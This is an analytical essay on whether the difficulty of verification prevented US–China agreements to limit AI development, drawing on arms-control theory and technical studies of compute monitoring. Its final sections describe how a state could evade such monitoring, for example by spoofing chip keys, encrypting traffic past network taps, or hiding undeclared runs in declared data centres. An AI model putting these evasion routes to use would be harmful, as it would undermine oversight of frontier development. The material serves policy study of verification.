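# Did the difficulty of verification prevent US–China agreements on AI risk?

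## The missing agreements and the explanations offered for them

American and Chinese companies lead the world in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Both governments have reason to fear these systems. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, warned that terrorists could use AI to design new pathogens, that military systems could set off a conflict by accident, and that a powerful system might one day pursue aims its makers never intended. Many proposals for joint restraint have precedents in nuclear arms control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes calls for international restrictions on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and for a worldwide moratorium on frontier development.

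By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had promised the other to stop short of some AI capability, to cap the computing power used to train a system, or to hold a system back until it passed agreed tests. They had agreed on a joint statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, an understanding between the two presidents that a person should be involved in any major military operation, and, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced, a dialogue on AI risks with a channel for communicating about incidents. None of these obliges either country to build less AI or to build it more slowly. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained how the military understanding would work in practice.

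People disagree about why the US and China have not agreed to limits on AI. Critics of "AI race" rhetoric blame that rhetoric. A common reply is that limits would have failed anyway, because neither government could have checked whether the other was keeping its word.

### Four terms

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks whether another is complying. Suppose both countries promised to keep every training run below a set amount of compute, the processing power used to train or run AI systems. Verification could include inspecting a data centre's records to add up the compute used, or searching satellite images for undeclared data centres.

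A limit on AI development is a commitment not to build, train or deploy certain AI systems, or to do so only under stated conditions. According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer that the United States and China might eventually work together on a "speed limit" for AI progress, though he thought it would be very difficult.

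Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications, exchanges of information and the AI incident channel, lower the risk that one side misreads the other, but don't limit what either can build. A declaration is a public statement of intent or principle with no procedure for checking compliance. One example is the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

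The claim at issue is that the United States and China would not agree to cap their training runs without verification. Two governments could make such an agreement and trust each other to keep it.

### The framing explanation

According to the framing explanation, agreements were missing because AI was presented as a race or a national security contest. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, gives one of the fuller accounts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country makes itself secure by dismantling safety oversight and getting ahead in AI. In his account, politicians and companies first describe AI as a contest that one country wins at the other's expense. Leadership in AI then becomes a matter of national survival, and only one answer to a policy question seems patriotic, even though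 several were reasonable. Any rule that slows developers seems to help the rival. Abiri writes that the same framing reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle".

Abiri easily finds examples of this rhetoric. Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing by saying that the United States would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. OpenAI, in a submission to the US government the same year, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". But both were arguing about domestic regulation, and showing that such rhetoric affected diplomacy would require separate evidence. Abiri also observes that American politicians are reluctant to accept strict constraints unless adversaries make comparable commitments. A limit that bound both countries, and that both could verify, would meet that condition, so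 verification could still matter even if his account of the rhetoric is right.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that US policy on AI and China "has blocked" progress towards an international safety regime. He reasons that no rules can be globally acceptable without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. He traces the policy to a belief about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. According to this belief, the country whose company first builds AGI will gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else. The belief helped to justify Washington's export controls, which from October 2022 onwards cut Chinese firms off from advanced chips. Triolo describes the resulting race as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

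His argument conflates race rhetoric with a set of policies. If Beijing held back from safety talks because of the chip controls, then race talk was only an indirect cause, and softer language with the controls still in place might have changed little. The distinction is an old one in this literature. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, assessed the risks of a race narrative alongside those of an actual race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) saw less need to separate them, because a race makes cooperation and dialogue less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". The difference is decisive for the framing explanation, because an actual race, with two governments each determined to get ahead, could block agreement even if nobody used the word.

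Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh has since taken a stronger position, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the narrative of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Abiri is less sure that Beijing is outside the race. He points out that Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and that China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a blanket licensing requirement that had appeared in the draft. He admits that the Chinese evidence is more circumstantial, because Beijing deliberates in private. If the race framing is mostly American, a change of tone in Washington might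 be enough to reopen the subject, but if both governments hold it, both would have to give it up.

### The verification explanation

According to the verification explanation, the distrust comes from the situation the two countries are in. Each would be worse off if it held back while the other secretly continued developing AI, and neither can see what the other is doing. Each therefore has reason to assume the worst, and would still have reason to if both used friendlier language.

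Sullivan argues that missiles and warheads have detectable signatures and can be counted, whereas counting algorithms is much harder, and working out everything a given algorithm can do is harder still. He adds that the line between peaceful nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear, while the same AI model may speed up medical research and help someone to kill. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, has gone further and said that the United States cannot verify Chinese compliance at all. Sullivan does not claim that. Verification is one of five differences he sees between AI and nuclear arms control, another being the number of private companies involved, and he concludes that talks should start sooner.

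People who say "it could not be verified" may mean quite different things. Rendall and colleagues ask whether a restriction on superintelligence would be verifiable and, if so, whether states would accept the monitoring. A third question is whether the monitoring, once accepted, would be good enough.

The most technical reading is that no technique could detect violations. Satellites can photograph little evidence of software. Tests of what an AI system can do are imprecise, as Rendall and colleagues note, so even an inspector with direct access to a system might misjudge it. They also expect improved algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so monitoring large data centres would no longer be enough. This reading is the easiest to refute, because a single workable method would disprove it.

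A more political explanation accepts that verification techniques exist but holds that they need access neither side would give. Access wide enough to show compliance may also reveal secrets or weaknesses, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. For example, an inspector who can confirm what a data centre is training may also learn how the training works, or what the intelligence services use the building for. Washington already accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, Associated Press reported, and both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China. Admitting Chinese inspectors would be a major departure from current practice. Still, the two sides could become more willing to grant access if relations improve, or if engineers find methods that reveal less.

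The most pessimistic explanation is that no attainable level of verification would satisfy either side. An inspection system that catches nine in ten violations would be tolerable for many weapons, since a few hidden missiles rarely change the balance between two large arsenals. But if one successful violation of an AI agreement could give the violator a lasting advantage over everyone else, catching nine in ten would be far from enough, and even ninety-nine in a hundred may be too few.

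That last reading depends on the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins for good, which Triolo holds responsible for the race. Someone who expects AGI to spread quickly, or rivals to copy it soon, can accept imperfect inspection, but someone who holds the winner-take-all belief cannot. Race talk could therefore have raised the standard of proof until no inspection could meet it, and an official who then complained about verification would be sincere. The framing and verification explanations compete when the obstacle is a missing technique, but they are much harder to distinguish when the complaint is that no technique is good enough.

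### A third possibility

One or both governments may not have wanted limits, even limits they could check. The United States held the lead, and President Trump said repeatedly that the leading nation "wins". Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, an essay written after the two governments held formal AI talks in May 2024, reported that many Chinese experts saw the American negotiating strategy as disingenuous, or as a gambit to lock China into second place. To them the risks of AI seemed abstract and distant, while export controls were already hurting Chinese companies. Better verification makes a limit less attractive to a government that thinks this way, because it would hold the country in second place more securely.

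Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, describes a similar obstacle in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Neither country has much reason to stop if it expects to end up ahead.

The US government may also have been unable to carry out an agreement. The Project Syndicate essay suggests that the Biden administration had probably concluded that it lacked the authority to regulate private uses of AI, and that a general AI law would have struggled in Congress and then in the courts. If so, the administration could have wanted a limit and trusted the inspectors but still had no way to bind American companies.

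Rendall and colleagues, however, do not think China is obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also take Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls, including by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, as a sign that the US government has not raced consistently. Governments that are not set on racing give up less by accepting a limit.

### What each explanation predicts

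All three accounts fit the absence of limits, so that absence cannot decide between them. They differ over what else the record should contain.

| Evidence | If verification was the obstacle | If framing was the obstacle | If a government did not want limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI development | Missing | Missing while race talk dominates, possible when it softens | Missing |
| Confidence-building measures and declarations | Common, because they need no checking | Missing while race talk dominates, back when it softens | Present where they cost little |
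| What officials say and pay for | They cite checking and fund research on it | They cite the rival and the need to lead | They may cite checking, but fund little research and propose no terms of inspection |
| Better techniques for checking | Agreement follows | Little change until the talk softens | Little change |

Measures that need no verification are the clearest test of whether verification was the obstacle. A hotline requires no inspections, so a government that refuses one has some other objection. Declarations are weaker evidence, because Abiri expects toothless statements to survive amid talk of a race, and a few of them would not count against his explanation. It also matters how hard they were to negotiate. Sullivan says the 2024 nuclear statement took more than a year, although it contained nothing to verify. He attributes the difficulty to Chinese scepticism about American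 risk-reduction proposals and to Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere.

Officials' statements about verification deserve some suspicion, because a government that never wanted a limit can easily cite verification as a respectable reason for refusing one. Research budgets and detailed inspection proposals are better evidence of a government's concern about verification, because they take more money and effort.

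Different versions of the verification explanation predict different effects from better verification techniques. If the obstacle was that no method could detect violations, a working method should make agreement more likely. If the obstacle was that giving inspectors access would expose secrets, only methods that expose fewer secrets will help. If no achievable level of checking would satisfy either side, better techniques should make no difference, which is also what we would expect if the governments did not want limits.

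Agreements that appeared just as race talk softened would be imperfect evidence for the framing explanation, because something else, such as a truce over trade, might have led the two governments both to soften their language and to sign. A case in which the talk changed but the rest of the relationship did not would be a better test.

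## What theories of arms control say about agreements that cannot be checked

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to stop. Political scientists have spent decades trying to explain why rivals so rarely do. Their theories provide the strongest support for the view that the difficulty of verification prevented US–China agreements on AI risk, but they also show which agreements must have been absent for other reasons.

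### Why rivals refuse deals that both would prefer

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that because war is costly, both sides in a war would be better off reaching the same settlement without fighting. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what stops them. One obstacle he identified is private information. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have reason to bluff. In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders gave the warnings little weight because they expected Russia to make such threats whether or not it meant them.

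The other main obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will have reason to break it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. Repeated dealings do not help, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate.

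Fearon stresses that two states can understand each other's motives perfectly and still be unable to make a deal. "Lack of trust arises here from the situation", he writes about wars that states start in order to stop a rival from growing stronger. The verification explanation is the same claim applied to AI.

Yet a commitment problem can remain even when verification is perfect. Before 1914, Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans so that Austria and Germany would not attack while Russia was still weak. Once it had grown stronger, Russia could have broken the promise openly, and Austria might have been unable to respond. A country that had become much more powerful through AI might also break a limit openly. When an official says that a limit "could not be verified", the deal in question may be one that would fail even with inspectors in every data centre.

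Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how states that want only to be safe can end up threatening one another, because many of the steps that make one state more secure make others less secure. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

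He used two games to show when states can escape the dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag, but anyone who runs off after a rabbit ruins the hunt for the rest. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter defects only if he fears that others will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so each is tempted to defect even when he trusts the other.

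Talk of an AI race could do a lot of damage in a Stag Hunt. If Washington and Beijing both preferred a joint limit to a race, each side's choice would depend on what it expected the other to do, and Jervis notes that a hunter who voices suspicion makes the others more likely to defect. Friendlier language would help less in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side would still be tempted to cheat and would give up the ability to do so only if the other had to give it up too.

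Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. Critics of describing AI development as a race believe that a similar omission biased thinking about AI.

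Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could withstand a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would be catastrophic. The dispute over whether the first country to build AGI would win permanently is much the same. Jervis adds that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are.

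### Why inspections can make a deal impossible

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating cannot fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side inspect. They built a model to explain why states so often refuse inspections.

The model has two states, A and B, which bargain repeatedly over a dispute. B can arm in secret. In each round, A either offers B a settlement or takes a costly action against it, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to spend money trying to arm, which may fail. A has some chance of detecting an attempt, and a better chance if B is open to monitoring. A never receives a false alarm.

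Without a deal, B keeps A out and tries to arm, because a stronger B can demand a better settlement. A has to tolerate this or act against it. A deal would save both money, and A can use the savings to reward B for not arming. If A catches B cheating, it withdraws the reward.

When A relies only on what it can see from outside, a deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that one round of spending produces the new arms, W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had them, V is what B gets if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of the attempt. The discount factor δ reduces the value of payoffs that arrive a round later. On the left, S is the value the deal saves, and so the most A can offer as a reward. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new arms are then obvious to everyone, or if it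 fails and A detects it, which happens with probability τ.

τ must be higher when cheating is quick or highly profitable. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum τ the "transparency requirement". Sometimes A can meet it with national technical means, which are its own methods of watching B from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Otherwise B has to cooperate, for example by admitting inspectors.

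Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspectors learned only whether B was complying. Suppose B could build a decisive weapon quickly and A could respond only slowly. Under a deal with perfect monitoring, A would see the cheating at once, and its response would take the same time as it would have without a deal. A would therefore be no worse off militarily for having signed, and both sides would have saved money in the meantime.

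That result assumes that enough access would make detection certain, which is reasonable for missile factories but less so for AI, because tests of AI systems are imprecise. Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore gives little support to the claim that no technique could detect violations, though it does support the claim that techniques exist but need too much access.

In practice, inspectors learn more than whether B is complying, which creates the transparency–security trade-off in the model. The more A learns, the more it gains by using the information against B instead of keeping to the deal. B can therefore safely allow only a certain level of access, and A needs a minimum level to be satisfied. If A's minimum is higher than B's maximum, no deal is possible.

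The size of the problem depends on how much access the monitors need and what other secrets they would find. A ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs covers a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning that material into bombs is much harder to monitor, because a country could do the work quickly at any of its many military bases and pass it off as testing conventional explosives.

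Coe and Vaynman apply the theory to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. Inspectors needed access to that office because it was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials largely overlooked the office's role in protecting him and took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. A refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of a government's motives, because the government may want to cheat, may not want the limit, or may fear what else the inspectors would see.

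The theory also fits some successful agreements. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took several years to build and could be watched by spies during that time. They did not limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military models. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish a class of nuclear missiles after the Americans devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing details of permitted ones.

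Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. By that measure the races were large, but the figure does not show what share of failed negotiations the trade-off explains.

### Telling civilian and military uses apart

Almost all technology is dual use to some degree, with both civilian and military applications. States have still limited reactors, rockets, aircraft and warships, all of which have civilian counterparts. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that dual use obstructs agreements through its effect on information.

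One theory of arms control focuses on two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. When it is low, monitors need to look more closely. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. When it is high, a closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. The worst combination is low distinguishability and high integration. Biotechnology comes close to it, because the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many commercial secrets.

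*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) ranks the computing behind frontier AI between biotechnology and missiles in fixed silos for ease of verification. Large clusters of chips are easier to find than fermenters because they need a lot of power and cooling. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector might also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

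A cap on training compute avoids part of the difficulty, because inspectors would have to measure how much computing went into a training run but would not have to decide whether the resulting system was for military or civilian use. Inspections could still expose other secrets at the site.

### A worked example

A simplified model with hypothetical payoffs shows how likely detection must be to deter cheating. It assumes that a country decides once whether to cheat and that there are no false alarms. Let G be the gain from undetected cheating, L the loss from detected cheating, and p the probability of detection. Cheating yields (1 − p)G − pL on average and complying yields zero, so the country complies when p is at least G/(G + L).

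If a strict cap on training runs offers a gain from undetected cheating (G) of 9 and a loss from being caught (L) of 3, the chance of detection must be at least 9/12, or 0.75, to deter cheating. For a modest limit with G = 1 and L = 3, the minimum is 0.25. If neither side gains by abusing a hotline, G is zero and the agreement requires no chance of detection.

Monitoring also exposes the inspected country's secrets. If each agreement is worth 3 to that country, and monitoring that detects cheating with probability p does it 5p of harm by exposing secrets, whether or not it cheats, then it will accept monitoring only up to p = 0.6, where the harm equals the benefit.

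| Agreement | Detection needed | Cost of exposure | Acceptable to the inspected country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cap | 0.75 | 3.75 | No |
| Modest limit | 0.25 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Hotline | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Strict cap, with inspections that expose half as much | 0.75 | 1.88 | Yes |

The strict cap fails even though the country would benefit from it and inspectors could detect cheating reliably enough. Any level of monitoring that would deter cheating exposes more than the country could tolerate. Inspections that reveal less but still deter cheating would solve the problem.

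The belief that the first country to reach AGI wins permanently makes the gain from undetected cheating (G) much larger. If G is 297 and the loss from being caught (L) is 3, the chance of detection must be at least 0.99 to deter cheating. The same belief may also reduce L, because nobody could punish a country that had already won. Late detection has a similar effect. Daley points out that discovering a banned training run after developers have finished and copied the model reveals the violation too late to serve as a warning.

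### Agreements that need no checking

The theory can explain why the US and China have not agreed to limits on AI, but not why they have not agreed to a hotline, or to any other measure that neither side would gain by breaking.

However, some confidence-building measures do tempt countries to cheat, so each has to be judged by what a country could gain from breaking it. Daley's main example is an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Both could keep developing AI, but either might gain by hiding a run and surprising the other, so he thinks the declarations would need monitoring. A country might also be tempted to break a promise to report accidents if an honest report would reveal a weakness.

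George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that deeper agreements, which demand larger sacrifices from states, need stronger enforcement because they create more temptation to cheat. Other scholars had concluded that enforcement matters little, since states generally comply with treaties even when it is weak. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that many treaties are shallow, asking states to do little they would not have done anyway.

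From their argument, we would expect rivals who cannot check on each other to agree to hotlines and to declarations that set no limits. But the argument can also be used to defend the verification explanation. If agreements without checking are bound to be shallow, governments may reasonably decide that they are not worth the trouble. The difficulty of verification would then be an indirect cause of even the missing declarations.

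In James Fearon's model of crisis bargaining, a statement that a government can make without giving anything up generally leaves the rival's demands and the risk of war unchanged. Every government will say whatever gets it the best treatment, so the rival learns nothing. A joint declaration in favour of responsible AI development has the same weakness, because careful and reckless governments could both sign it. Fearon also thought that a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

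The reply is less convincing for hotlines, because Fearon's result depends on one side gaining by misleading the other. If both sides want to avoid an accidental war, they have good reason to tell the truth, and Fearon himself says communication should easily solve a problem like the Stag Hunt. Declarations can also be somewhat credible if breaking them would hurt leaders politically at home.

The reply also predicts that a government will be indifferent to a channel it considers worthless. It may never set one up, and it has no reason to bargain hard over the terms or to suspend the channel in protest, since withdrawing something worthless puts no pressure on anyone.

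### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Coe and Vaynman expect technology to help with verification. They credit satellites with making some Cold War agreements possible, because each side could watch the other without access to its territory. They also suggest that a third party could carry out inspections and report only whether a country was complying. Both sides would have to trust the third party, though, and the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

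Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that better monitoring can make an AI agreement harder to reach, because the software that detects a banned training run can also find patterns in data that looked harmless. Regular reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and records of power consumption. The rival could also store all this data and analyse it again with better AI later.

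A country that expects this will share less data. Its rival then becomes less certain that it is complying and asks for more access, while domestic opponents of the agreement cite the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard. That standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. In the worked example, better analysis would raise both the chance of detection and the harm from exposure, and agreement would become harder if the harm rose faster than the chance of detection.

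Daley adds that how much certainty is enough is a political question that no instrument can settle, and that this was true even in the 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections. Opponents of a compute limit could cite any conceivable way of evading it as proof that the whole agreement was unverifiable.

This is a plausible account of how negotiations could go wrong, but Daley does not show that it would happen. By contrast, the missile sensor of the 1980s gave inspectors the one fact they needed and little else. Daley wants AI monitoring to do the same, a quality he calls "filterability". The system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what inspectors have collected and kept. He says it is still conjecture whether this can be done against a hostile state. If he is right about the danger, more powerful monitoring could fail to produce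 an agreement even where verification was the obstacle.

### When the leader does not want limits

All of this assumes that both countries want some restraint. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that much of the arms control debate concerns how to prove compliance without inviting espionage, but first considers why adversaries negotiate at all. Daley says more bluntly that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". He argues that if a large lead in frontier AI brings a lasting advantage, the leader has no reason to accept monitoring, although the country behind may welcome it.

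Coe and Vaynman answer an older version of this argument. They say that even a government that believes in nuclear superiority should want to achieve it as cheaply as possible, so that belief alone does not rule out a deal. The leading state could agree to limits that preserved its lead, and both sides would save money.

That answer is weaker for AI. In Coe and Vaynman's model, arms are purely a cost, but AI companies sell what they build, so a cap on AI would sacrifice commercial and scientific benefits as well as military ones. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that their model leaves out such losses. Between the world wars, for example, a ban on all civilian and military motor vehicles would have made limits on armies easier to monitor, but it might have harmed the civilian economy too much.

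The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and says the competition is for compute, chip factories, talent and energy. But inspectors can count chips and factories, so the argument is more persuasive about why governments would not want a cap than about why they could not check one.

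A limit that preserved the leader's advantage would also have to be acceptable to the other side. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as three purposes governments have pursued through arms control, and finds all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A rival that suspects the other side is seeking advantage may refuse terms even if it could verify them. Many Chinese experts were already suspicious of American motives in 2024.

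The rival may also worry about later disputes. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because, as Fearon recounts, the Finns feared Stalin would use them to press for more. A country that accepted second place in AI might similarly be weaker in every later dispute.

The leader's reluctance explains more of the lack of limits if the leader is confident of staying ahead. Daley thinks limited monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. A leader with those doubts would benefit from knowing what its rival was building, and might let the rival see some of its own work in return.

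## Technical studies of whether limits on AI development could be checked

The United States and China could agree to declare their large training runs, as in Daley's example, and define a large run as one that uses more than a set amount of compute. This would restrict developers less than a cap on compute, but a cap would need the same checks, because a government that can hide a large run can also exceed a cap undetected.

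*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four parts. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared runs happened as described, that those runs met the agreement's conditions, that nobody had used a declared data centre for an undeclared run, and that nobody had built an undeclared data centre. Anyone trying to cheat would target the check that was easiest to fool, so the system is only about as reliable as that check.

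### The size of a hidden run

The number of chips a training run needs is its total compute divided by what one chip can do in the time available:

N = C / (r × t)

C is the total compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), r is the number of operations a chip delivers each second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. A chip that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice, contributes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP over a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds). Power use is assumed to be 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server.

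| Total compute | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | 4 kW |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP draws as much electricity as about 33,000 American homes. The chips alone cost about $870 million at $30,000 each, a price Baker and colleagues use. Anyone hiding the run would have to buy tens of thousands of specialised chips, then house, power and cool them without attracting attention. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about $9 million of chips, which would fit in a single room and use no more power than a small factory.

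A cheater could do the large training run with fewer chips and less power by taking longer. Over 400 days, the run would need about 7,200 chips and 10 MW, but rivals would probably have advanced by the time it finished.

### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start counting there. For chips already in use, inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. These visits could begin immediately if a country let inspectors in.

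Inspectors could detect a large diversion of chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 29,000 of them to a hidden site. If inspectors pick 100 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the country has moved only 290 chips, the same check has a 3% chance of finding one missing, and inspectors would have to examine more than 10,000 chips to reach 95%.

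Counting a country's chips reveals how much compute it has and where. Baker and colleagues consider this information less sensitive than what the chips are doing, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

A country could most obviously evade a register by using chips that were never on it. It might have bought them before counting began, smuggled them in, or made them in a factory that inspectors do not visit. Gaming graphics cards are another gap, because the best are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

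*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on the location, users and uses of exported chips that could be in place within about a year. It suggests that the same checks could help monitor an international agreement. Exporters can impose conditions on their customers, but they have no such control over chips that China designs and makes for itself. Counting the chips in both countries would require inspectors in the Chinese and American supply chains.

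Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay before each reply would set a maximum distance between the chip and that server. This might reveal only the chip's general area, so it exposes less than a visit. But each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably need better protection before anyone could rely on this method.

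### Finding undeclared data centres

A country can look for hidden data centres with its national technical means. Satellites can photograph construction sites and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show waste heat. Analysts can combine these images with power records, suppliers' documents and social media posts. The inspected country gives up little, since its rival is already watching from outside. American and Soviet negotiators accepted this kind of surveillance in the SALT I agreements, which barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites.

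*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on an analysis according to which open sources can reveal a data centre with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s, or 14 MW at 1.4 kW a chip. A site for the 10²⁶ run would be almost three times that size, and a site for the 10²⁴ run about 3% of it. The figure comes from only one analysis, and smaller sites may also be detectable. But researchers have done little work on active concealment, so a government determined to hide a large site might succeed.

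A state could hide a data centre underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility. Baker and colleagues note that each disguise brings its own risks of discovery. For example, few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, and the staff of any company hired to do it would be witnesses.

A state that knew the location of every data centre would still not know what each one was being used for. A 40 MW data centre might be training a new model or answering questions from the public. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) doubt that spying and hacking could give a state reliable, continuing access to detailed information about a rival's computing. The simplest way to cheat may therefore be to carry out an undeclared training run in a declared data centre.

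### Logging what the chips do

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector without special tools can learn essentially nothing about what a computer is computing, even from the same room. The data centre would need to log each large job, including the code, the data and the resulting model, and someone other than the data centre's owner would then have to check the log.

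The most detailed log would come from the chips. A chip could sign a digital certificate for each job, confirming which code and data produced which model. But the inspected country controls the building and may also control the chip's designer. Baker and colleagues describe a poor record of chip security even against attackers without a government's resources. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke into a certified Intel security component, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own related technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Flaws built into a chip generally cannot be repaired, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

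Network taps, which are separate devices on the cables between chips, avoid some of these problems. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data. A tap could record a random sample of this traffic for inspectors to compare with the log. Taps could be retrofitted to existing data centres and built from simpler parts that both countries could examine.

A tap would also be a nearly ideal spying device, because the traffic it records may include the model and the code. Both countries would have to approve the taps' design, take some of them apart to look for hidden functions, and restrict what they could send out. A country trying to cheat might encrypt the traffic or route it through connections that the taps do not cover. Covering every connection would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without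 Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic in a way both sides could trust, but the design is only schematic.

Power meters would expose much less. If a data centre used more electricity than its declared work required, or took longer than it should have, inspectors would have reason to suspect another job. But this method is imprecise. In a country with a million declared chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days would take up 2.9% of their time. With ten million chips, it would take up 0.3%. If inspectors could account for only 95% of the computing, the whole run could fit within the other 5% in either case. It may therefore be easier to hide a run in a large, legitimate industry than in a secret building.

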